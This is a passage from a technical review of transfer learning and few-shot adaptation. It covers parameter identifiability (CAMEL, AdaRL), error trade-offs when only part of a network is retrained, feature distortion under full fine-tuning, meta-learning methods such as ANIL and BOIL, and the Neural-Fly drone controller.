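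Later work extends the result. *Neural Context Flows for Meta-Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2024) proves a similar proposition for differential equations that are affine in their parameters. In its experiments, the method recovered two coefficients of the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey equations up to a linear map. For nonlinear systems, *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves a weaker result: parameters that vary between trajectories can be recovered up to their order and a smooth invertible transformation of each one. For example, a learned parameter might be the logarithm of a mass. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) develops identifiability theory for systems whose state is also hidden, with the context inferred from a few examples.

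### How CAMEL performed

Blanke and Lelarge first tested CAMEL on the electric potential around three point charges at fixed positions, which is linear in the charges. After training on 10 tasks, CAMEL identified the charges of new systems with an average relative error below 1%. With three measurements of a new system, its mean squared prediction error was 0.0002. ANIL, which also retrains only the last layer but uses gradient steps, had an error of 3.5 with the same three measurements. In a test with four charges, CAMEL also adapted well to negative charges after training only on positive ones.

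The table compares CAMEL's mean squared errors after adaptation with those of three other methods. R2-D2 retrains the last layer by ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution, and CoDA is the context-vector method of Kirchmeyer and colleagues.

| System | CAMEL | R2-D2 | ANIL | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point charges | 0.00010 | 0.00012 | 0.00092 | 0.082 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.0031 | 0.0085 | 0.025 | 0.81 |
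| Robot arm | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Upkie (wheeled robot) | 0.0082 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Capacitor, a tenth of full misalignment | 0.00019 | 0.00042 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| Capacitor, full misalignment | 0.026 | 0.00031 | 0.036 | 0.026 |

In the robot tests, all in simulation, each model had to predict the control force or torque that produces a given motion. When Blanke and Lelarge doubled the mass of the cart during a run, CAMEL adapted quickly and identified the new mass, but ANIL did not. On Upkie, which needs 200 control updates a second, ANIL and CoDA adapted too slowly to be used. These tests did not meet the conditions of Proposition 1. The training inputs came from trajectories that differed between tasks, and the cart model had four features and four training tasks, although the proposition requires fewer features than tasks (r < T). The conditions are therefore sufficient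 for recovery but not always necessary in practice.

The capacitor experiment tests CAMEL on parameters that do not enter linearly. The capacitor's two plates are not quite parallel, and the field depends in a complicated way on the angle and position of the upper plate. For small misalignments, this dependence is approximately linear. At a tenth of the full misalignment, CAMEL identified the angle and position well, and calculating w from their known values gave the same error, 0.00019, as adapting to 30 measurements. Identification got worse as the misalignment grew, and at full misalignment CAMEL's prediction error was over 100 times higher.

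R2-D2's result at full misalignment does not fit this account. The paper's text describes CAMEL and the baselines as performing similarly there, but in the table CAMEL's error is 84 times R2-D2's. R2-D2's error is also lower there than in the easier, nearly linear case. The conference version, *Interpretable metalearning of physical systems* (2024), has the same entry, and the appendix table with standard deviations omits R2-D2. The entry may be a misprint. The R2-D2 column may instead be correct and the text out of date, since the text describes ANIL as the best baseline in the tracking tests even though R2-D2 has lower errors on both the cart and the arm. In that case, a linear last layer can handle the strongly misaligned capacitor, and CAMEL's high error comes from its training rather than its linear form. The paper does not give enough information to tell which explanation is right.

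### Identifying what changed without its value

Finding out which parts of a system differ between domains is a more modest goal than finding the parameter values. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, pursue it for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They describe each domain k by a short vector wₖ of change factors, which stay constant within the domain. Each component i of the environment's state follows

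sᵢ,ₜ = fᵢ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, wₖ, noise),

where a is the agent's action. Binary masks record which entries of sₜ₋₁ and wₖ, and whether the action, affect component i. The rewards and the agent's observations have similar equations. The functions and masks are common to all domains, so only wₖ needs estimating in the target domain.

Their structural identifiability theorem shows that the data determine the masks if the states are observed and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. The masks specify which state components and actions influence which others, which of them influence the reward, and which of these relations change between domains. The Markov condition means that missing links in the graph of influences imply the corresponding statistical independences. Faithfulness means that there are no other independences, such as those that arise when two influences cancel exactly.

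The proof pools the data from all the domains and treats the domain number k as one more variable. Two variables have no direct link exactly when they are independent given some set of the others, so independence tests reveal the links, and the order in time gives their direction. If a state component depends on k given every set of the other variables, its equation must differ between domains. The converse needs a further assumption, stated only in the appendix, that a component whose equation changes stays dependent on k given any set of the other variables. Without this assumption, the method may find only some of the changes.

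For a set of pendula, the theorem would establish that the equation of motion differs between them but would not give I or mg. In practice, the learned change factors can still track physical values. When Huang and colleagues varied the simulated cart and pole, the learned factor was a linear function of gravity and an increasing but nonlinear function of the cart's mass. With 50 target samples and a value of gravity outside the training range, the method scored 508 on average, compared with 440 without the masks. A fixed policy trained on the pooled source domains scored 205, and one trained entirely on the target domain scored 694. The method also did well on the video game Pong, where the agent sees only images, which violates the theorem's assumption that states are observed.

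*Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang et al., 2022) allows the change factors to vary over time. If the factors are observed, the data determine the whole graph. If they are hidden, the data still determine both the links among states, actions and rewards and which state components the factors affect, but not how the factors influence one another.

### How many source domains are needed

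When the varying quantities are hidden and mix nonlinearly, identification requires many different source domains. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, work out how many for a model with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They assume that an invertible, smooth function g generates each image x from hidden variables:

x = g(z_c, z_s).

The distribution of z_c is the same in every domain, but the distribution of the n_s changing variables z_s differs between domains. Each changing variable is a domain-specific increasing function of an underlying variable whose distribution is the same in every domain. The label depends only on z_c and these underlying variables.

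Their first theorem shows that the data determine each changing variable up to reordering and an invertible transformation. It assumes that the hidden variables have smooth, positive densities and are independent of one another within each domain. It also requires 2n_s + 1 domains that differ sufficiently. For each domain, the first and second derivatives of the log-density of each changing variable form a vector of length 2n_s. The theorem needs 2n_s + 1 domains because the differences between one reference domain's vector and 2n_s others must be linearly independent at every value of z_s.

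A single Gaussian variable shows why having enough domains does not guarantee that the condition holds. The first and second derivatives of its log density are −(z − μ)/σ² and −1/σ², where μ is the mean and σ² the variance. With n_s = 1, three domains are needed. If they have different means but the same variance, the second derivative is the same in all three, so the two difference vectors are parallel and the condition fails. Means of 0, 1 and 0 with variances of 1, 1 and 4 satisfy it.

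A second theorem identifies z_c as a block, meaning that the learned version contains the same information as the true one, with nothing mixed in from z_s. It requires that, for every set of hidden values not defined by z_c alone, at least two domains give the set different probabilities. This condition replaces the first theorem's requirement on the number of domains. When both theorems apply, the unlabelled target data and the labelled source data together determine the joint distribution of images and labels in the target domain.

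The theorem requires fewer domains than earlier theory, which often needed 2n + 1 domains for n hidden variables in total. With 64 hidden variables, four of which change, it requires nine domains instead of 129. Most datasets have fewer than nine. Kong and colleagues used these numbers of variables on PACS, an image dataset with four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), including the target. Their method averaged 93.5% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the best earlier method, but the theorem cannot explain this result because PACS has too few domains.

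Their synthetic experiments did test the theorem, which requires five domains when there are two changing variables. The correlation between the true and recovered changing variables was 0.67 with three domains, 0.80 with five, 0.90 with seven and 0.91 with nine, so recovery improved steadily, without a jump at five. Fewer domains may be enough for a weaker goal. *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2023) tries to recover only the space that the changing variables span, not the individual variables, and its accuracy in synthetic tests levelled off above three domains.

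### Good predictions from the wrong parameters

In some systems, wrong parameters predict as well as the true ones, or better. *Discovery of unobservable parameters via physical embedding* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated radio receiver in a fast-moving vehicle. The receiver must recover the transmitted symbols without knowing the channel, which distorts the signal, or the frequency offset, which rotates its phase. A neural network estimates both from the received signal, and a fixed formula then uses the estimates to reconstruct the symbols. Training penalises only errors in the symbols, so the estimates need not approach their true values.

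Different combinations of channel and offset can reconstruct the symbols equally well, because a rotation of the channel's phase can largely cancel an error in the offset. When the trained network's offset estimate was wrong by Δθ, it rotated the channel estimate by about −πΔθ, close to the theoretical correction, and reconstruction quality hardly changed. In networks trained to match the true parameters, the channel errors did not compensate for the offset errors in this way.

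At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the method recovered the symbols with an error rate of 0.000 to three decimal places, compared with 0.008 for a baseline that used the true offset and the true channel at a set of reference points. The fixed formula interpolates the channel between reference points, which causes errors even when the values at those points are exact. The network can adjust its estimates to offset these errors. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because the network also supplies a learned estimate of the channel between reference points, which the baseline lacks. With noisier signals, below 15 decibels, networks trained on the true parameters were slightly better.

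The advantage carried over to new conditions. Cheng and colleagues trained the network on one type of channel at 120 km/h and tested it without retraining on simpler and more complex channels, and at speeds up to 360 km/h. On a complex channel at 360 km/h, its error rate started at about 0.28, while networks trained on the true parameters started at 0.70 or more and needed 10,000 target samples to catch up. These gains are relative, however, as the method still got 24% of symbols wrong on the complex channel type at 35 decibels.

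This is consistent with the pendulum example, because the receiver estimates its parameters afresh from each signal and uses them only to decode that signal. A matching correction can therefore cancel an error in the offset every time. The adapted pendulum model keeps the values it learned at ω = 2, and errors in I and mg that cancel at that frequency do not cancel at ω = 3. If someone re-estimated I and mg from new torque measurements at every frequency, wrong values would be harmless for the pendulum too.

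The paper's second application, magnetic resonance imaging, has an ambiguity that does affect the output. The scanner records the product of the image and the sensitivity of each receiver coil, so doubling the sensitivities and halving the image gives the same measurements. Cheng and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss that pushes the combined sensitivity towards one inside the body and zero outside it.

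Identification is also necessary when the parameter itself is the quantity of interest, such as the mass of a robot's load, or when someone wants to set w from known physical values. For prediction alone, it matters only if the settings that fit the adaptation data give different predictions on inputs the model will later receive. When the model is linear in w, one can check for such disagreement before measuring any outputs, by testing whether the features of the planned adaptation inputs span those of the later inputs. For the pendulum, one could tell from the planned motions alone that swings at ω = 2 are not enough. If the network is nonlinear in w, one can use the derivatives of its output with respect to w in place of the features, but the check is reliable only for small changes in w.

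## How the amount of target data changes the answer

Retraining fewer parameters can raise the error floor, but it also leaves less room to fit noise. Which effect matters more depends on the number of target examples. For least squares, one can calculate the answer exactly.

### The trade-off in least squares

Suppose the model is linear in its k retrained parameters, as in linear probing. Let V be the n × k matrix of frozen features for the n target inputs. Let the labels be y = μ + ε, where μ holds the true values and ε is independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares projects y onto the space spanned by the columns of V. The fitted values are Hy, with H = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and their expected squared error against the true values is

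(1/n) E‖Hy − μ‖² = (1/n) ‖(I − H)μ‖² + (1/n) E‖Hε‖².

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The term with μ is the error floor, not counting the noise variance σ². The term with ε equals σ²k/n, because E‖Hε‖² is σ² times the trace of H, and a projection onto k dimensions has trace k. So

expected excess error = floor + σ²k/n.

This example sets σ² = 1 and compares a small retrained part, with 10 parameters and a floor of 0.05, to a large one with 1,000 parameters and no floor.

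| Target examples | 10 parameters, floor 0.05 | 1,000 parameters, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 0.5 |
| 19,800 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |
| 200,000 | 0.05005 | 0.005 |

The errors are equal when 0.05 + 10/n = 1,000/n, which gives n = 990/0.05 = 19,800. Doubling the noise variance or halving the floor would double this number. If retraining the small part had no error floor, it would have the lower error for any amount of data.

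The calculation assumes a fixed design, so it measures error at the same n inputs used for fitting. The error is larger on new inputs. If the features are Gaussian, the variance term for the large part becomes σ²k/(n − k − 1), so the large part's error at n = 2,000 is about 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the crossing moves to about 20,800.

The calculation also requires n to be larger than k, because otherwise the sample does not determine the parameters. A modern network under full fine-tuning nearly always has more free parameters than target examples. The parameter values it reaches then depend on where training starts, which the least-squares calculation does not account for. A network that starts from good source values and moves only a little can do far better than σ²k/n suggests.

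### What the source data have to supply

So far the frozen features have cost nothing. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, include the cost of learning them. There are T source tasks with n₁ examples each. All tasks share a matrix that reduces d inputs to k features, and each task has its own k weights on those features. The learner estimates the shared matrix from the source tasks, freezes it, and fits k new weights to n₂ target examples. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most

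σ² ( dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂ ).

The term dk/(n₁T) is the error in the learned features. The shared matrix has dk entries, and all n₁T source examples help determine them. More target data does not reduce this term, so it limits how far the error can fall. The term k/n₂ is the variance from the least-squares fit. With d = 1,000, k = 10 and 100 source tasks of 2,000 examples each, the feature term is 10,000/200,000 = 0.05. These numbers match the table above, where the large part corresponds to learning all 1,000 coefficients from target data alone.

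The bound requires diverse source tasks. Their weight vectors must cover all k dimensions, as with CAMEL, but here they must also cover them fairly evenly.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to nonlinear features and other losses. The shared features come from a class H and the task-specific final stage from a class F. With t source tasks of n examples each and m target examples, their bound is, again up to logarithms,

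(1/ν) √( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt) ) + √( C(F)/m ).

Here C measures the complexity of a class, which for simple classes grows with the number of parameters. The source data must determine one set of features and t final stages, while the target data must determine only one final stage. The number ν measures task diversity. Imperfect features do at most about 1/ν times as much harm on the target task as they do on average across the source tasks. When ν is small, a fault in the features can do little harm on the source tasks but much more on the target task. The square roots make this bound weaker than the linear one, so halving the last term takes four times as many target examples instead of twice as many.

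Both bounds assume that one set of features suits the source and the target, so neither includes the error that a real mismatch would leave however much target data was available. They also apply only to learners that freeze the features and retrain the final stage. Full fine-tuning requires a different analysis, because its result depends on the path that training takes.

### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

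Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse this path in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, for a model that is fine-tuned on one kind of data and then tested on another. They call test inputs in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning examples, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

In a two-input example of this problem, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Source training has produced the correct b = (1, 1), the new last-layer weight v starts at zero, and every fine-tuning example has x₂ = 0. Linear probing trains only v, which reaches 1, so the network is correct on all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, while b₂ gets no gradient because x₂ is always zero. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training ends when vb₁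 = 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network then fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Stopping early does not help, because v only rises from 0 to 0.79 during training.

The general theorem covers linear networks vᵀBx with k features, where the fine-tuning examples leave many input directions uncovered. It gives a lower limit on the out-of-distribution error L at every moment of full fine-tuning:

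√L ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖)/(1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

- Σ is E[xxᵀ] for the out-of-distribution inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue, σ_min(Σ), is positive only if those inputs extend in every direction.
- θ is the largest principal angle between the space of pretrained features and the space of directions missing from the fine-tuning data. The cosine is zero if some combination of the features lies entirely within the directions that the fine-tuning data cover.
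- φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²| measures how far the initial last layer v₀ is from the correct one, v*.
- w* is the true coefficient vector, and ε bounds the error in the pretrained features.

With perfect features (ε = 0), linear probing reaches zero error out of distribution under mild conditions, while full fine-tuning never does. With poor features, the right-hand side of the theorem's bound drops below zero, so the bound gives no information. In distribution, full fine-tuning does better when the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them on the data it sees and linear probing cannot.

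Since φ is large when the last layer starts from random values or zero, Kumar and colleagues propose fitting the last layer first and then training the whole network. In the two-input example, the first stage ends at v = 1 with no remaining error, so the second stage changes nothing. Their proof that this method protects the features covers only the case where the features are perfect, and linear probing alone would have been enough there. The support for using it with real networks is therefore experimental.

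Their experiments used six training sets and ten out-of-distribution test sets. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Method | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. The gap was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects, where linear probing reached 79.7% and full fine-tuning 55.5%. The two exceptions were test sets built to replicate the training data closely. On one of them, CIFAR-10.1, full fine-tuning reached 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%.

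Small samples do not explain the result, since the training sets ranged from 20,000 to more than a million images. Overtraining does not explain it either, because full fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by out-of-distribution accuracy. Feature quality did matter, consistent with the theorem. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better out of distribution on a set of animal photographs, reaching 71% against 66% for linear probing.

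The direct evidence of distortion is less clear-cut. In the linear theory, features do not move in directions missing from the fine-tuning data. In the animal experiment, however, full fine-tuning moved the features of out-of-distribution images almost as much as those of in-distribution images (0.0167 versus 0.0188 on average, a difference of about 11%). Fitting the last layer first made both movements at least 17 times smaller, so the experiment supports this remedy more strongly than the exact mechanism described by the theory.

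How many examples full fine-tuning needs to beat linear probing depends on whether the test data are in distribution. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which linear probing could win in distribution with very few examples, but full fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets with more than 30 examples per class. Out of distribution, even a million examples may not be enough if they all miss the same directions.

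Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied clients, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their data and then adapt it locally. Longer local training improved or maintained accuracy on a client's own data but reduced it on other clients' data. Smaller learning rates, sparser updates and a penalty on moving away from the shared model did not stop the decline. Fitting the last layer first gave a better balance between accuracy on a client's own data and accuracy on other clients' data. Steigstra, Milyaev and You (2025), in *Predictive Quality Assessment for Mobile Secure Graphics*, trained models to judge phone pictures of anti-counterfeiting patterns printed on a digital press. On patterns printed on an offset press, a small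 model on top of a frozen general-purpose network did better than a fully fine-tuned network.

### Freezing the last layer instead

Freezing can also keep training from damaging the last layer. In Theorem 1, Lee and colleagues describe a shift where retraining only the first layer reaches zero target loss but full fine-tuning does not, even though both could express the solution.

Suppose a model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), and source training has left v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0) because source inputs vary only in the first two coordinates. In the target domain the third coordinate varies too, and the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. The few target examples all have x₂ = 0. Retraining only b gives (1, 1, 2), which is correct everywhere because b₂ keeps its source value. Full fine-tuning also changes v. It ends with vb₁ = 1 and vb₃ = 2, while v² − b₁² − b₃² stays at its initial value of 0,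 so v⁴ = 5 and v ≈ 1.50. Because b₂ is still 1, the prediction for (0, 1, 0) rises from the correct value of 1 to about 1.50.

In the theorem, source inputs fill a space of d_src dimensions. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half lie in d_orth new dimensions at right angles to it. The labelling rule is the same linear function throughout, there is no noise, and the network has a single hidden feature. If

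10·d_orth·log(2/δ) < n < d_src,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, first-layer retraining reaches zero target loss and full fine-tuning has positive loss at every moment. With five new dimensions and δ = 0.05, n must be at least 185 and less than d_src. The lower limit ensures that the sample covers all the new directions. The upper limit ensures that it misses some of the old ones.

The proof that full fine-tuning fails has two cases. If v has moved from its source value, predictions are wrong in the old directions that the sample does not cover, because the features there have not changed to compensate. If v is at its source value, the conserved quantity fixes the length of b. In that case, b is correct only if its random initial component in the new directions had exactly the right length, which has probability zero.

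The retrained first layer has more parameters than there are target examples, so the formula σ²k/n does not apply to it. The source values fill in what the target examples leave undetermined. The theorem shows that full fine-tuning has a positive loss, but not that the loss is large. The advantage of retraining only the first layer depends on the sample being small, because once the examples cover every input direction, a linear network that fits them exactly is correct on every input. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with corrupted images, the advantage of retraining only the first block also shrank as the target sample grew.

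### Which solution training prefers

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) calculate how the scale of the initial weights affects the degree to which full fine-tuning preserves or distorts source features. They use diagonal linear networks, which are linear models whose coefficients βᵢ are built from products of a first-layer weight and an output weight. After source training they keep the first-layer weights, reset the output weights to a common value, and train both layers on the target data.

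Training selects the coefficient vector with the smallest penalty among all those that fit the target data exactly. The initial weights determine the penalty. The table shows the penalty's three limiting forms, where sᵢ are the coefficients learned from the source. The last column gives the solution for a single target example with x = (1, 2) and y = 2, after source training has produced s = (1, 0.01).

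| What training favours | Penalty | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Few non-zero coefficients, whatever the source | Σ \|βᵢ\| | (0, 1) |
| Coefficients that were large in the source | Σ βᵢ²/\|sᵢ\| | (1.92, 0.04) |
| Neither | Σ βᵢ² | (0.4, 0.8) |

Anguita and colleagues prove that no initial scale gives the full preference for both few coefficients and source coefficients, though a fourth, intermediate regime has some of each. Making the first-layer weights small relative to the output weights before source training shifts the network's preference from source coefficients towards sparse solutions. Both preferences disappear if all the initial weights are large or the output weights are reset to a large value, so source training does not help in either case.

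Strong reuse needs the fewest target examples when the target task uses all the coefficients that were active in the source, but a stronger preference for sparse solutions does better when the target uses only a tenth of them. If there were too few source data to determine the source coefficients accurately, weaker reuse can help even when the tasks overlap completely, because it lets fine-tuning correct the errors in those coefficients.

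The analysis focuses on noiseless labels, so the error comes from having too few examples to determine the coefficients. The error formula relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but it matches simulations of these networks. The evidence from deep networks is weaker. Anguita and colleagues trained an image classifier on 98 classes and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images, as the theory predicts, but the ranking of individual weight scales by accuracy was not always consistent.

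### Two conflicting benchmarks from March 2026

Two benchmarks published in March 2026 disagree on whether full fine-tuning beats parameter-efficient methods. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it does, even with 10 or fewer training images per class. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) reports that adapters match or beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 15 settings while training about 1% as many parameters.

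Luo and colleagues drew 600 small classification tasks from each of ten datasets. Each task had too few images to set some aside for choosing the learning rate (the size of the training steps) or the length of training. So they found good values for each method on a separate dataset, trained models with a grid of values around those, and averaged the models' outputs.

Their tables support a narrower conclusion than their text. Full fine-tuning clearly beat prompt tuning on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for text, averaging 82.7% against 80.1% to 81.5% for the prompt methods. But retraining only the text encoder did best, at 83.8%. With the image encoder alone, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0%, LoRA 81.2%, adapters 81.4% and linear probing 77.2%. In a paired comparison over 6,000 tasks, LoRA led full fine-tuning by 0.85 points, and LoRA was ahead on all four datasets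 where the difference was statistically significant.

Luo and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning comes so close with so few images because it keeps the weights near their source values, which prevents overfitting. It changed the weights of each block by 0.01 to 0.07 in total length, while LoRA changed them by 0.4 to 1.0. This explanation fits the earlier point that counting parameters overstates the variance when training starts from a good place. However, LoRA was at least as accurate despite the larger changes, so small changes cannot be necessary for this accuracy. Averaging many models may also have helped full fine-tuning, since it reduces the variance that freezing is meant to avoid. In one test with a single image per class, the average of several models scored 63.4%, while the best individual setting scored 61.9%.

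Khazem used three vision transformers and the standard training sets of five image collections, which have far more images per class than the few-shot benchmark. The adapters' lead was larger here than in that benchmark, reaching 10.6 points on CIFAR-100 with the largest network. If variance alone decided the outcome, their lead should have been largest in the few-shot benchmark.

Differences in tuning could explain this. Khazem trained every method with a learning rate of 0.001. In Luo and colleagues' tests of full fine-tuning, the best learning rates for the pretrained layers were 20 to 1,000 times smaller, between 0.000001 and 0.00005. The comparison is rough because those tests used another network and much less data, but Khazem's own results also suggest that 0.001 was too high for full fine-tuning. Averaged over the five collections, full fine-tuning scored lower with the 86-million-parameter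 network (88.9%) than with the 5-million-parameter one (89.5%). Across the main and additional datasets, it scored below training the last layer alone in 9 of 27 settings. Khazem varied the learning rate for adapters, where it made little difference, but not for full fine-tuning.

Khazem attributes the adapters' lead to the low-rank constraint, which limits overfitting, and supports this with a bound that has the same structure as the least-squares formula. For adapters of rank r in L blocks of width d, the excess error is at most of the order of

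√(σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …) + √(Ldr/n),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the change in features that the target task requires. The first term is the floor and falls with rank, while the second is the estimation error and rises with it. For CIFAR-10 and the middle-sized network, Ldr is about 74,000 at rank 16, more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound is too loose to predict an accuracy. Measured accuracy kept rising, from 97.56% at rank 8 to 97.85% at rank 64.

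The settings where adapters lost give better evidence of a floor. Full fine-tuning beat adapters on photographs of house numbers and food with the two smaller networks, and on CIFAR-10 with the smallest. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 64 closed about half the gap on house numbers for the middle-sized network. The other results suggest that the shared learning rate put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. If so, it cannot explain why adapters lost in these settings.

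## Training a model so that only a small part needs to change

Both benchmarks started from finished networks. The original training of such a network minimises its error on the source data and takes no account of which part someone might later retrain, so it is partly luck whether the frozen part suits a new domain. The alternative is to train on several source domains at once and give each domain its own copy of the small part. With K source domains, training looks for

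min over θ of Σₖ min over wₖ of Lₖ(θ, wₖ),

where Lₖ is the loss on domain k. The inner minimum is the adaptation step, so a good θ is one that leaves little error after w has adapted. CAMEL is a design of this kind in which w enters linearly.

In the earlier example with two swapped coordinates, retraining the last layer failed because the first layer had discarded the second coordinate. If training includes both the original and the swapped inputs, with a separate last layer for each, discarding either coordinate leaves an error in one of the two domains. The shared first layer therefore has to pass on both coordinates. Training this way helps only with the kinds of change that occur between the training domains.

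### Feature reuse in meta-learning

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), a 2017 algorithm, lets every parameter adapt, so one can observe which parts change. Its inner loop starts from shared initial weights and takes a few gradient steps on a handful of examples from one task. Its outer loop then adjusts the initial weights to reduce the error that remains on other examples of the same task. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues asked in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) whether the inner loop learns new features for each task or mostly reuses those in the initial weights.

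They trained classifiers on miniImageNet, a set of photographs from which each task takes five classes. Each classifier had four convolutional layers and a last layer, called the head. They then froze layers while the network adapted to tasks with new classes. Freezing all four convolutional layers lowered accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one labelled image per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The score was above 0.9 for the convolutional layers and below 0.5 for the head.

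ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", adapts only the head, both during training and afterwards. It reached 46.7% and 61.5% on the same tasks and ran about four times as fast as MAML at test time. But training on many tasks was not enough to produce good features. When Raghu and colleagues trained on the tasks jointly, without task-specific adaptation, the features were worse than random ones.

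The benchmark favours this result in two ways. The head has to change in any case, because the first output might stand for dogs in one task and airplanes in the next. The test classes also came from the same collection of photographs as the training classes. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) tested the opposite design on larger shifts. Its method freezes the head during adaptation and retrains the layers below, so the features have to change to fit the head. The table gives accuracies in percent with one labelled image per class, where guessing would give 20%.

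| Training images → test images | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet → miniImageNet (both varied) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| miniImageNet → birds | 40.5 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Birds → cars | 32.2 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| Cars → birds | 29.6 | 28.3 | 34.8 |
| Cars → miniImageNet | 27.0 | 28.7 | 33.7 |

BOIL had no lead over ANIL when trained on one of the two varied collections and tested on the other, and its largest leads came after training on cars alone. *Meta-ticket* (2022) takes such results as a sign that feature reuse may be suboptimal for generalising to new domains. However, BOIL also beat ANIL by 10 points when both the training and the test images were cars (56.8% to 46.8%), so distance between domains cannot fully explain its advantage. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL, but report that it stayed ahead when they tuned each method separately.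 BOIL also reuses some features, since its early and middle layers changed little during adaptation and most of the change was in the later convolutional layers.

### Neural-Fly

Neural-Fly is a controller for drones in strong wind, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*. It has to predict the aerodynamic force that a standard flight model leaves out. This force depends on the wind and on the drone's state x, which consists of its velocity, its orientation and the commands to its rotors. The model is

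f(x, wind) ≈ φ(x) a(wind).

Here φ is a small network that has four outputs and stays the same in all winds. Each of the three force components has its own four coefficients, so adaptation changes 12 numbers.

For the training data, the drone flew random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. This gave 36,000 measurements. Each training step then has four parts:

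1. Choose one wind condition and draw two separate batches of its measurements.
2. Fit a to the first batch by least squares.
3. Update φ to reduce the error on the second batch, allowing for the way a depends on φ.
4. In about half of the steps, update a second network, the discriminator, which predicts the wind condition from φ(x) alone.

The loss in part 3 also includes an adversarial term, which falls when the discriminator does badly. The term is needed because a drone leans into the wind, so its orientation reveals the wind speed. Without it, φ could learn one formula for typical weak-wind orientations and another for typical strong-wind orientations, and use the same coefficients for both. That would fit the training data, but a drone in strong wind that briefly took up a weak-wind orientation would get the wrong formula. With the adversarial term, information about the wind has to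 go into the coefficients a. After 300 passes through the training data, the version with the term had a lower error on new flight paths than the version without it. O'Connell and colleagues advise keeping the term's weight small, because a large weight can worsen predictions. This is plausible because orientation also affects the force.

In flight, the controller updates a 50 times a second, using the errors in both the predicted force and the drone's position. The update also pulls a towards zero, which keeps the estimate stable when the flight path gives no information about some of the coefficients, as with the pendulum that swings at one frequency. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is at most the largest value over time of

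C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖).

In this bound, ε is measurement noise, λ is the strength of the pull towards zero, and ȧ is the rate at which the correct coefficients change. The term d is the part of the force that no choice of a can express, so it corresponds to the error floor.

The table shows the average distance from a figure-eight path, in centimetres. INDI is an established method that estimates the missing force directly from measurements, without learned features.

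| Controller | 0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |

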